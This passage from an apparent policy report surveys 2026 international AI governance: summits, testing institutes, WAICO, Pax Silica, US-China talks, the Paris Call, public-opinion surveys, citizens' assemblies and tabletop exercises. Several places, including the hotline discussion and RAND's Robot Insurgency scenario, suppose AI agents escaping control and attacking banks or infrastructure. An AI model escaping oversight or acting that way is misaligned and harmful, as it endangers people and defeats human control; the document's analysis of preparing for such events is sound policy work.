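The shift had begun before Paris. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) scored the aims of 15 international AI bodies and agreements. For aiming to close the gap between rich and poor countries, Bletchley got 0 out of 2 and Seoul got 1. The newer themes gave poorer countries more reason to attend, and probably made it easier for the United States to sign again. But governments lost the one regular meeting of leaders that had been mainly about the dangers of frontier AI.

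### Government testers with no right to test

Several governments have institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. They formed an international network in November 2024. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that the network has eleven members, of which only Kenya and Singapore are from the global South. China is not a member. Members have tested some models jointly to see whether different members get the same results, which is useful groundwork for any future inspectorate.

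The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes in 2025. The network's new name is arguably more accurate, since measuring a model does not make it safe, but it also reflects a change in what governments want to be seen doing.

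The network cannot require developers to provide a model. Its members depend on national arrangements, which in the United States are voluntary. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the American institute made testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June President Trump signed an order allowing developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order rules out compulsory licensing. It is unclear whether the institute's testers will be able to use the pre-release access.

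Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain instead that the institutes do not monitor systems already in use, because they have an average budget of about $10 million and concentrate on frontier models. They found fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments across the global South in a decade, although researchers have counted 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such audits and would benefit if funders required more of them. Their point still matters for legitimacy, because a government whose hospitals already rely on unaudited software may see little reason to support a network that studies other dangers.

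### The G7 and the Council of Europe

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies and the EU, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs a reporting framework in which companies describe how they follow the code. This makes their practices easier to compare, but nobody visits the companies to check their answers.

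G7 officials updated the Hiroshima process's framework in May 2026. A month later the leaders met at Évian in France, had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and adopted nine declarations. Tanner and colleagues note that none of the leaders' texts mentioned the Hiroshima process. The process may be useful to officials, but the leaders' silence makes it a weak basis for anything more demanding.

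The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone furthest in law. In September 2024 it opened for signature a convention that requires parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Canada and Japan have signed, but the convention binds only parties that ratify it. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members.

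Even wide ratification would change little for frontier AI. The convention leaves out national defence and lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Each party can also choose whether to apply the convention's rules directly to private companies or deal with those companies in some other way. Parties report to one another on what they have done but face no penalty for doing too little.

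### China's organisation and America's supply chain

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish it at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. China presents it as a way for countries to build their own AI and narrow the gap with the leading countries.

Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argue that WAICO fills an empty position. They calculated each body's orientation as

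(sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

with each term scored 0, 0.5 or 1 according to how much the body emphasises it. WAICO scored +2, the UN bodies 0, the Council of Europe convention −1.5 and the EU's AI Act −2. WAICO was also the only organisation that combined a positive score on development and sovereignty with membership open to any state, whatever its values.

The formula exaggerates the contrast, because it treats safety as the opposite of development. A body that fully emphasised both would score 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that emphasised neither. China's action plan lists safety and controllability among its principles. The scores also come from founding documents, because WAICO had little else to assess when Guey and colleagues were writing in June. WAICO scored one out of five for formal structures such as a budget and voting rules.

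In July, Tanner and colleagues' institutions held a discussion among AI policy specialists, whose names they withheld. Some speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments, and pointed out that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They thought China had done more to help poorer countries by releasing models that anyone can download than through WAICO. Their description of WAICO seems fair so far, although most organisations have little to show soon after their founding.

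The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Its declaration is not binding. Ten more partners joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 24, and Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement. The State Department has offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a platform that would record where goods came from and speed them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

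Pax Silica's membership matters for verification, although safety is not its purpose. The chip registry described earlier would need help from the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, which have power over ASML and TSMC. A customs platform could supply some of the records. China would have little reason to trust a registry run by its rival, so members would have to give China some access or hand the records to a neutral body.

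### What the United States and China agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November. AI came up at each meeting.

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Fudan University (2026) said the meeting helped the two countries deal with each other more pragmatically on AI. Trump and Xi discussed guardrails but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). By July officials were planning the first formal AI dialogue of Trump's presidency, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

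This time, both governments published what they had agreed in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two texts side by side, and they match closely. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. However, the White House stated that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text calls it AI throughout.

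Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an American company's AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese bank, Washington might call at once or wait until it knew whether the company was at fault. An agreed list of incidents and a time limit for reporting them would help each side interpret the other's silence.

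The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

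This second agreement is known only from Bessent's description. It appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account says Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control, but it describes no specific mechanism. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

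Bessent's wording leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him speaking first of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then of "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without human involvement would break the first version but perhaps not the second. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, the White House put the agreement in writing and its scope was clear.

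Both governments kept competing over chips despite the talks. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes hand-holding and a brief hug but says the disputes over chips remain unresolved. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

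At the Shenzhen summit, Trump also told the other leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for human control. Trump's statement makes it unlikely that his administration would accept an inspectorate, though it does not rule out a hotline or a narrow deal with China.

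### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting Paris Call for AI Safety and Security gained states within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, bringing the total to nine states, but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

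OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed Macron's Paris Call. Google, Meta and China did not, and neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Several leading American companies therefore accepted commitments that their government did not sign.

The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages improves on rules that apply only when a model goes on sale, because the systems most likely to speed up AI research may never leave the company. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories promised to share warnings about serious incidents.

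Many of the promises are qualified. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate", and governments will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth. It also sets no deadlines, so the signatories, unlike the Seoul companies, have no date by which others can say they have failed. The aims also differ slightly between versions, since the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need urgent results and the Canadian version of the same sentence omits it.

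The Paris Call built on earlier appeals. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that on 21 September leaders from more than twenty countries, but not France, had asked for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI. Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20 would be a harder test of whether these ideas can spread, because it includes both the United States and China.

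### Companies that ask governments to slow them down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated the leaders' statements as new commitments, but nobody outside the companies can enforce them.

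A company that slows down alone falls behind the others, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. If the companies agreed to slow down together, they might break competition law. Both problems give them a reason to ask for legislation.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible rules for frontier developers. They would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

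The wait shows why a national law would not be enough. Suppose a company produces a much stronger model every six months. If it had to stop work for three months each time, it would need nine months per model and complete four in three years, while a foreign rival working at the original pace would complete six. The real loss would be smaller, because the company's staff could keep working with the older model while they waited. But a lead of a few months could still disappear, so the companies have good reason to want China to adopt similar rules.

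David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies do sometimes welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. Testing that cost a fixed $20 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 20% of the revenue of a company with $100 million.

The charge fits some of Amodei's proposals better than others. Compulsory assessments and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more, unless the law exempts it. The waiting period mostly restricts whoever has the strongest model, so it is unlikely to protect the leading company. Company leaders could be right about the danger and still hope to profit from the remedy. Lawmakers can deal with part of the problem by having people with no stake in the companies set the tests and thresholds.

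### The bodies compared

The table applies the five tests to all of these arrangements and, in its last row, to the UN's panel and Dialogue.

| Arrangement | Speed | Coverage | Knowledge | Enforcement | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Fair, about one a year | Wide, often with both leading powers | Good, through the safety report | None | Fair, and better since New Delhi |
| Institutes network | Fair | Eleven members, without China | Good on models that companies share | None | Weak in the global South |
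| G7 Hiroshima process | Fair | Rich democracies and willing companies | What companies choose to report | None | Weak outside the G7 |
| Council of Europe convention | Slow | Mostly Europe, little military AI | Parties' own reports | Binding after ratification, but no penalties | Good on human rights |
| WAICO | Untested | 29 signatories, none Western | None yet | None | Open to all, but led by one power |
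| Pax Silica | Fast at adding members | Much of the chip supply chain, without China | Some, if the customs trial works | None in the declaration, though members control key supplies | Weak among outsiders |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Fast to agree, untested in a crisis | The two leading powers | What each side volunteers | None | Weak, since others have no say |
| Paris Call | Fast to sign, no deadlines | Nine states and several top developers | Promised, not yet delivered | None | Fair, but few states |
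| Company calls to slow down | Fast | Heads of the leading American developers | Very good inside each company | None without a law | Weak, because of self-interest |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Panel fairly good, Dialogue poor | Nearly all states, no military AI | Good on public research | None | Good among governments |

Several arrangements in the table do well on coverage and a few do well on knowledge, but almost none has any means of enforcement. Combining them would therefore not create a body that could make a powerful state or company stop.

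### Crowded functions and empty ones

Nearly every arrangement has produced principles. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that documents from very different bodies share a story in which AI opens an inevitable new era that brings both opportunities and risks. If the era is new, old solutions seem out of date, which helps justify another declaration or forum. That is a good reason not to treat the number of such documents as evidence that the era is new.

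Several other functions have more than one provider:

- *Scientific assessment.* The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel cover much of the same research, and Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both.
- *Methods for testing models.* The institutes network, the UN's telecommunications agency, a Chinese state institute and the Paris Call signatories are all working on them.
- *Incident reporting.* The Hiroshima framework, the Paris Call and the US-China channel all deal with it, without a shared rule on what to report.
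- *Protecting children.* The G7 adopted a declaration in June, the UN Secretary-General proposed a pledge in July, and dozens of countries signed another text in Paris in November, as The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026) reported.

Some duplication is useful. Scientists writing one report can correct errors in another, and a government that distrusts American testers might accept the same result from Chinese ones. Duplication can cause problems in incident reporting, where a warning has to reach the right people quickly. If one system classifies an escaped AI agent as a cyberattack and another classifies it as a loss of control, officials may not notice that both reports describe the same event.

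No international body can inspect a frontier developer, look for a hidden data centre or check whether a company has kept its Seoul promises. None has set a shared limit on what AI developers may build. No standing group has the authority to decide within days what to do if an AI system escapes or an intelligence explosion begins. The US-China channel could carry the first warning, but the two governments have not published any plan for what they would do next.

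The functions that none of these arrangements performs are the ones that would burden powerful states and companies the most. This is consistent with the treaties discussed earlier, in which governments quickly agreed to share information but were slow to accept intrusive inspection, if they accepted it at all. A shortage of forums does not explain these gaps, since at least ten arrangements already exist and any of them could have tried to fill them.

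### Faster clubs or rival blocs?

Supporters of small groups can point to the US-China talks. The two governments reached a written agreement on incidents just over four months after a summit where they signed nothing, while UN members took more than 21 months after the Global Digital Compact to hold a two-day meeting. The two countries also have about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers (75% in the United States and 15% in China), according to UN panel figures that Tanner and colleagues cite, so an agreement between them would cover most of the development that matters.

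But small groups have been fast partly because they have agreed on so little. Announcing a channel takes less time than agreeing on what it will be used for. The groups that could move fastest also often lack at least one of the two leading powers. The Paris Call includes neither, and the institutes network and Pax Silica lack China.

Several participants in the July discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would make governments think of AI governance as a contest between two camps. The two groups also leave out more than 100 of the UN's 193 members, even assuming that no country belongs to both and that every EU member counts as part of Pax Silica.

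The evidence that countries have split into fixed blocs is mixed. India belongs to BRICS, a group of emerging economies that includes China, and also signed the Pax Silica declaration in 2026. Ideas have also spread between blocs. Participants in the July discussion noted that the *International AI Safety Report*'s main categories of risk now appear in Chinese AI law, although the report began at a summit that Britain organised.

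Competition between the camps might encourage talks. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators claimed Washington wanted the September dialogue because it feared China's new partnerships. The timing only weakly supports this claim, since Trump and Xi had already discussed AI in May, two months before the WAICO signing. Still, the rivalry did not prevent an agreement.

Small groups look most useful where a few members can do everything required. Two governments can run a crisis channel, and a handful can track most new advanced chips. Small groups are a poor way to decide who gets access to AI or which risks the rest of the world should bear, because the people most affected have no part in the decision. Natorski argues that states still make the decisive choices even when companies take part, and little about the Paris Call contradicts this. OpenAI and Anthropic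 can promise to share warnings, but they cannot commit the United States to act on them.

Blocs would do much more damage if countries had to choose between them. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica members already want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. If Washington made that access depend on staying out of WAICO, or Beijing set a similar condition for Chinese models, a country could lose access to models because of the forum it joined.

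## Surveys, citizens' assemblies and crisis exercises

Governments and companies set up almost all the arrangements described so far, but the public would have to live with them and officials would have to run them in an emergency. Surveys and citizens' assemblies give some idea of what the public would accept, and crisis exercises give some idea of how officials might behave.

### Do people want international rules?

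Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey experiment from December 2025. They surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied in their aim (safety or innovation), who would develop the rules (governments or technology firms), and whether regulation would be national or international.

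People slightly preferred international rules to national ones. International proposals won roughly 51.5% of the time and national ones 48.5%, a gap of about 3 percentage points. By comparison, a proposal aimed at safety was 12 points more likely to win than one aimed at innovation.

Preferences also differed by country. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, Chinese respondents preferred national ones, and Americans showed no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore found no overall preference for international rules in China or the United States, the two countries that any agreement on frontier AI most needs. The samples came from an online panel, which probably missed many poorer people in India and South Africa, and some people in China may hesitate to tell a pollster that they support international regulation.

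Support for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or the workplace, but people don't necessarily want to keep AI out of war. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), based on 9,000 people in nine countries, describes opinion on military AI as "conditionally permissive". Contrary to its authors' expectations, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use.

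American opinion seems to depend on how the question is worded. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found that Americans preferred multinational oversight and public-private partnerships to other ways of governing AI, although the same people had rated American dominance in AI as very important. Perhaps Americans associate "multinational" with allies and "international level" with the UN.

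People who want international rules also don't necessarily trust anyone in particular to write them. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, according to dev.ua. Combs (2025) reported in *AI anxiety* that people tended to trust their own country most. Pew asked about governments and the EU, so its results don't show how much people would trust a UN body.

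Trust also follows political loyalties. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 53% of Australians on the right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% of those on the left. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance* (Li, 2026) finds that geopolitical rivalry shapes which actors people trust, though those who support international cooperation and think AI benefits society are more trusting even of rivals. A regulator that people associate with one power may therefore lose support if that power becomes unpopular.

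The share of people in a country who trust their government to regulate AI can vary a lot between surveys. Pew found that 44% of Americans did, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*. Stanford HAI's AI Index gives a figure of 31%, the lowest of any country it compares.

Most surveys of specialists are too old or don't cover whether AI needs new international institutions. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers, who trusted international and scientific organisations much more than national militaries to shape AI in the public interest. But fewer than a fifth of those invited replied, and the survey took place three years before ChatGPT's release. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts about safety practices for AI companies, and almost all of them wanted companies to assess risks before releasing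 a model. Because the questions were about companies, the answers don't show whether the same experts would want a new international body.

### Support without a price

People give up nothing by supporting global rules in a poll, but a real agreement might delay a useful medicine, let foreign inspectors into data centres, or bind a government to a ruling it had voted against. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals mentioned no such drawbacks.

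The researchers did ask separately whether respondents' country should work with others on global problems, "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Those who agreed had a stronger preference for international AI rules. Some of the others might turn against a proposal that spelled out the loss of sovereignty.

Climate research suggests how a survey on AI agreements could work. In a study published in 2013, Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of possible climate agreements, each with a monthly cost to the household. Support fell as the cost rose, but it increased when more countries took part and when the agreement included a small penalty for countries that broke it. People may therefore accept some enforcement if it assures them that others will pay too. To find out whether this holds for AI, a survey would have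 to state the costs.

Hope and Damluji address costs a little more directly in *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* In their yearly Ipsos poll, over 22,000 people in 31 countries say whether they want their taxes to go towards global problems and whether international institutions should be able to enforce solutions. Agreement with both rose in 2026. The poll is not about AI, though, and its tax question doesn't specify an amount, so someone who would pay $5 a year and someone who would pay $500 could give the same answer.

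Support for a ban also depends on which alternatives a survey offers. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters a series of forced-choice questions that included the arguments against regulation. In *The AI Safety Majority*, the institute reports that 66% chose mandatory safety standards and 21% chose a ban on more powerful systems. When the only alternative was no rules at all, 63% chose a temporary ban.

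### What the UN consultation measured

Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN invited written submissions from governments, organisations and individuals, and received more than 1,500. Tanner and colleagues note that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that over half the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group.

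The difference is plausible, since a ministry in a country with few AI specialists and little computing power has good reason to want more of both before it discusses superintelligence. But the form may have exaggerated the difference. The submission from the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) shows that the form asked respondents to select up to four of seven themes that "reflect your priorities for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". An official who thought safety was the world's most urgent problem might still have ticked capacity-building because that was what the ministry could work on.

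Ticking four boxes also doesn't show which theme a government considers most important. Suppose nine out of ten governments tick safety as their first choice, while all ten tick capacity-building as their fourth. If the UN only counted ticks, capacity-building would come first by ten to nine.

"Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" can mean different things too. The phrase might appeal to both someone worried about losing control of superintelligence and someone worried about faulty welfare software. In its submission, the Global Digital Rights Coalition asked the Dialogue to move beyond a "narrow focus" on AI safety and deal with harms that people in the global South already experience.

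The submissions would not have been a representative sample of world opinion even with a perfect form, because the respondents chose themselves. For example, 3,000 of 10,000 organisations might put safety first. If 20% of those write in but only 4% of the other 7,000 do, the UN receives 600 submissions that put safety first and 280 that do not. Safety then has 68% support among the submissions but 30% among the organisations. Collecting ten times as many submissions in the same way would not reduce this error.

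IT-Online reports that more than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July, and presents this as an area of consensus. That is about a third of the total, and people who think a UN forum is pointless are unlikely to write to one. A consultation for the 2027 Geneva AI summit drew 55 submissions, and its organisers stated that their analysis did not rest on a representative survey, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. Open consultations are better for finding problems and ideas that the organisers missed than for measuring support.

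### Ordinary people chosen by lottery

A citizens' assembly reduces this bias by inviting people at random. The members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote on recommendations. Enthusiasts cannot join without an invitation, though people who are invited can still decline.

The Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, held in 2021, was the first attempt to do this for the whole world. The organisers chose 100 places on a map by lottery, with populous areas more likely to come up. Local partners found several candidates near each place, and a second lottery picked one for each. The 100 members met online for 68 hours and sent a declaration to that year's UN climate conference in Glasgow.

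A second assembly, on food and climate, used a similar method in 2026 but slightly favoured the regions most threatened by climate change, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. Its 105 members, from about 60 countries and territories, spent 42 hours in online sessions between January and March. They agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85% support. During the discussions, support for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming shifted by 29 percentage points, or about 30 members. Rich Wilson of the Iswe Foundation, one of the organisers, reports these results in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (2026).

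Wilson writes that nobody engineered the shift. It is too large to be explained by a few people changing their minds at random, but someone chose the speakers and the briefing material. To separate the effect of discussion from the effect of the speakers, organisers would have to give a second group different speakers, or none.

Similar experiments on AI have been shorter or closer to ordinary polling. In 2023 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. This was a deliberative poll, in which participants answer the same questions before and after talking in small groups. Their views shifted modestly on many questions. But Meta chose the subject, and how chatbots should behave is a very different question from whether states should inspect data centres.

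The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, held seven rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025 with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Participants answer questions and explain their reasons through an AI-assisted interface. Each round has about 1,000 people, an average of 14 per country, so the results describe the world as a whole better than they describe any one country. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 55% trusted AI chatbots but only about 34% trusted AI companies. *How the World Lives with AI* adds that 37% thought AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives. If governments ever let an AI system interpret an agreement, people might object more to the company that trained it than to the system itself.

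| Experiment | How organisers chose people | Number | Effect on views | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Assembly on climate, 2021 | Lottery of places, then of people | 100 | A joint declaration, which does not show how far each member had moved | Glasgow negotiators received it but had no duty to respond |
| Meta-Stanford forum, 2023 | Samples in four countries | About 1,500 | Modest shifts on many questions | Meta could use or ignore the results |
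| Global Dialogues, 2025 | Stratified samples from about 70 countries | Over 6,000 | Rounds track opinion, not the effect of discussion | Published for policymakers and developers |
| Assembly on food and climate, 2026 | Lottery of places, then of people | 105 | A 29-point shift on one issue | Organisers shared it with policymakers, with no binding decision |

Democracy Without Borders reported that a coalition that began at the 2025 Paris AI summit planned a global deliberative poll on AI with 10,000 people from over 100 countries. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland drew up 20 proposals on AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). A regional assembly is easier to run because everyone shares a language, but it cannot test whether people from rival countries would listen to one another.

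### Officials in an invented crisis

The American research organisation RAND runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to Girven, RAND had held 52 sessions using nine scenarios by late 2025, and the aim is "preparedness" rather than prediction. In a typical session, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising an imaginary US president, first on a crisis and then on a new development that usually makes it worse.

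In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion project to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already built AGI and asks for government help. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six sessions. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried most about safety would have given up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. The players had all received the same briefing, so the disagreement came from what they already believed about the value of a lead and the danger of AI, which are the beliefs that distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from the assurance game.

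The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't learn until the second turn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), also in *Infinite Potential*, report that players who blamed China wanted to prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to stop it spreading. They could hardly do both, and a wrong guess in the first few days could make an enemy of the country whose help they most needed. A trusted channel for reporting AI incidents would be valuable in this situation.

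RAND has also tested its method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, and then a rival developer published an equally capable model with few safeguards. The officials argued over whether this was a national crisis and wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They also had to decide whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They found international negotiations too slow for the crisis and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly. The exercises are useful evidence of what officials feel they lack, but they did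 not measure how long such negotiations would take, because the participants were not negotiating with another country's real government.

In the simulation game *Intelligence Rising*, rival teams play the United States, China and two technology companies over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, at least 39 of which included some players with expert knowledge of AI.

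Companies and governments usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese one. Spying was common, and government policy tended to follow events. Agreements to slow down were rare, and at least one team usually cheated on them. Talks often began only near the end of an exercise, too late to settle terms that satisfied both countries. The best results came when the teams recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years and agreed on strict verification.

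In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. Discouragingly, no team ever took it. Many of those players worked on AI or were training to do so, and had spent part of the game telling governments how important safety was.

The game's design may explain some of these results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they helped design the game, ran the sessions and wrote the study, "explicitly and implicitly pushing narratives in particular directions". Facilitators often asked each party to an agreement, in secret, whether it wanted to cheat. A real government would have to think of cheating itself, find people to do it and keep them quiet. The players also knew the game would end that evening, so a team that waited might never get to deploy its AI, and a team that cheated would not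 have to deal with its victims afterwards. Facilitators filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

RAND's scenarios have a similar problem. Smith and colleagues report that working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need, but the scenario withheld that information from the start. They also chose to emphasise loss of control. Of the 50 players in their four sessions, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials. Patterns that appear in every session may come from the script, so differences between players facing the same script are more informative. *Two Moonshots* is the better evidence because it shows that experienced people can read the same intelligence and recommend opposite policies.

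### Is global deliberation feasible?

The two climate assemblies showed that ordinary people from dozens of countries can discuss a difficult subject for weeks and agree on something specific. A global assembly on AI would be harder to balance. If organisers filled 105 seats in proportion to population, India and China would have about 18 members each and the United States about four. That would be fair to the world's people, but American officials could easily dismiss the assembly's conclusions.

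An assembly would also be slow. The organisers of the 2026 assembly drew the locations in September 2025 and presented the results the following June, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*. Nine months is a reasonable time to decide how to share the benefits of AI, but far too long to decide what to do about an escaped agent. A standing group of people who already understood the subject could meet sooner.

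The 29-point shift and the Meta forum suggest that deliberation changes people's minds, at least while they are taking part. But the participants were private citizens with no orders to follow. A diplomat who found the other side's argument convincing would still need permission from home to act on it. *Intelligence Rising*'s designers report that they grew more afraid of military conflict over AI as they ran the games, though people can also be persuaded by scenarios they wrote themselves.

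There is good evidence that deliberation by citizens changes policy within countries, but only weak evidence that it changes policy between them. Ireland held referendums on same-sex marriage and abortion after citizens deliberated on both, and voters approved both changes. France turned several of its climate assembly's 149 proposals into law. In each case, a government had asked for the recommendations and had the power to act on them.

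The European Union came closest to doing this across borders. Its Conference on the Future of Europe in 2021 and 2022 included four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens (Fortune, 2023). Politicians adopted the parts that did not change their powers, and the European Commission later held citizens' panels before some of its own proposals. National leaders have not taken up the treaty changes that some of the recommendations required, although the European Parliament asked them to.

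In July 2026 a group of organisations launched a Citizens' Track on AI, which they hope to link to the UN Dialogue and the 2027 Geneva summit, according to Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance*. The Dialogue cannot bind its members, so the track could not bind them either. The track's organisers could still ask governments to promise, before the citizens meet, to respond publicly to each recommendation and explain any they reject.

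## Institutional proposals: the case for and against new forums and norms

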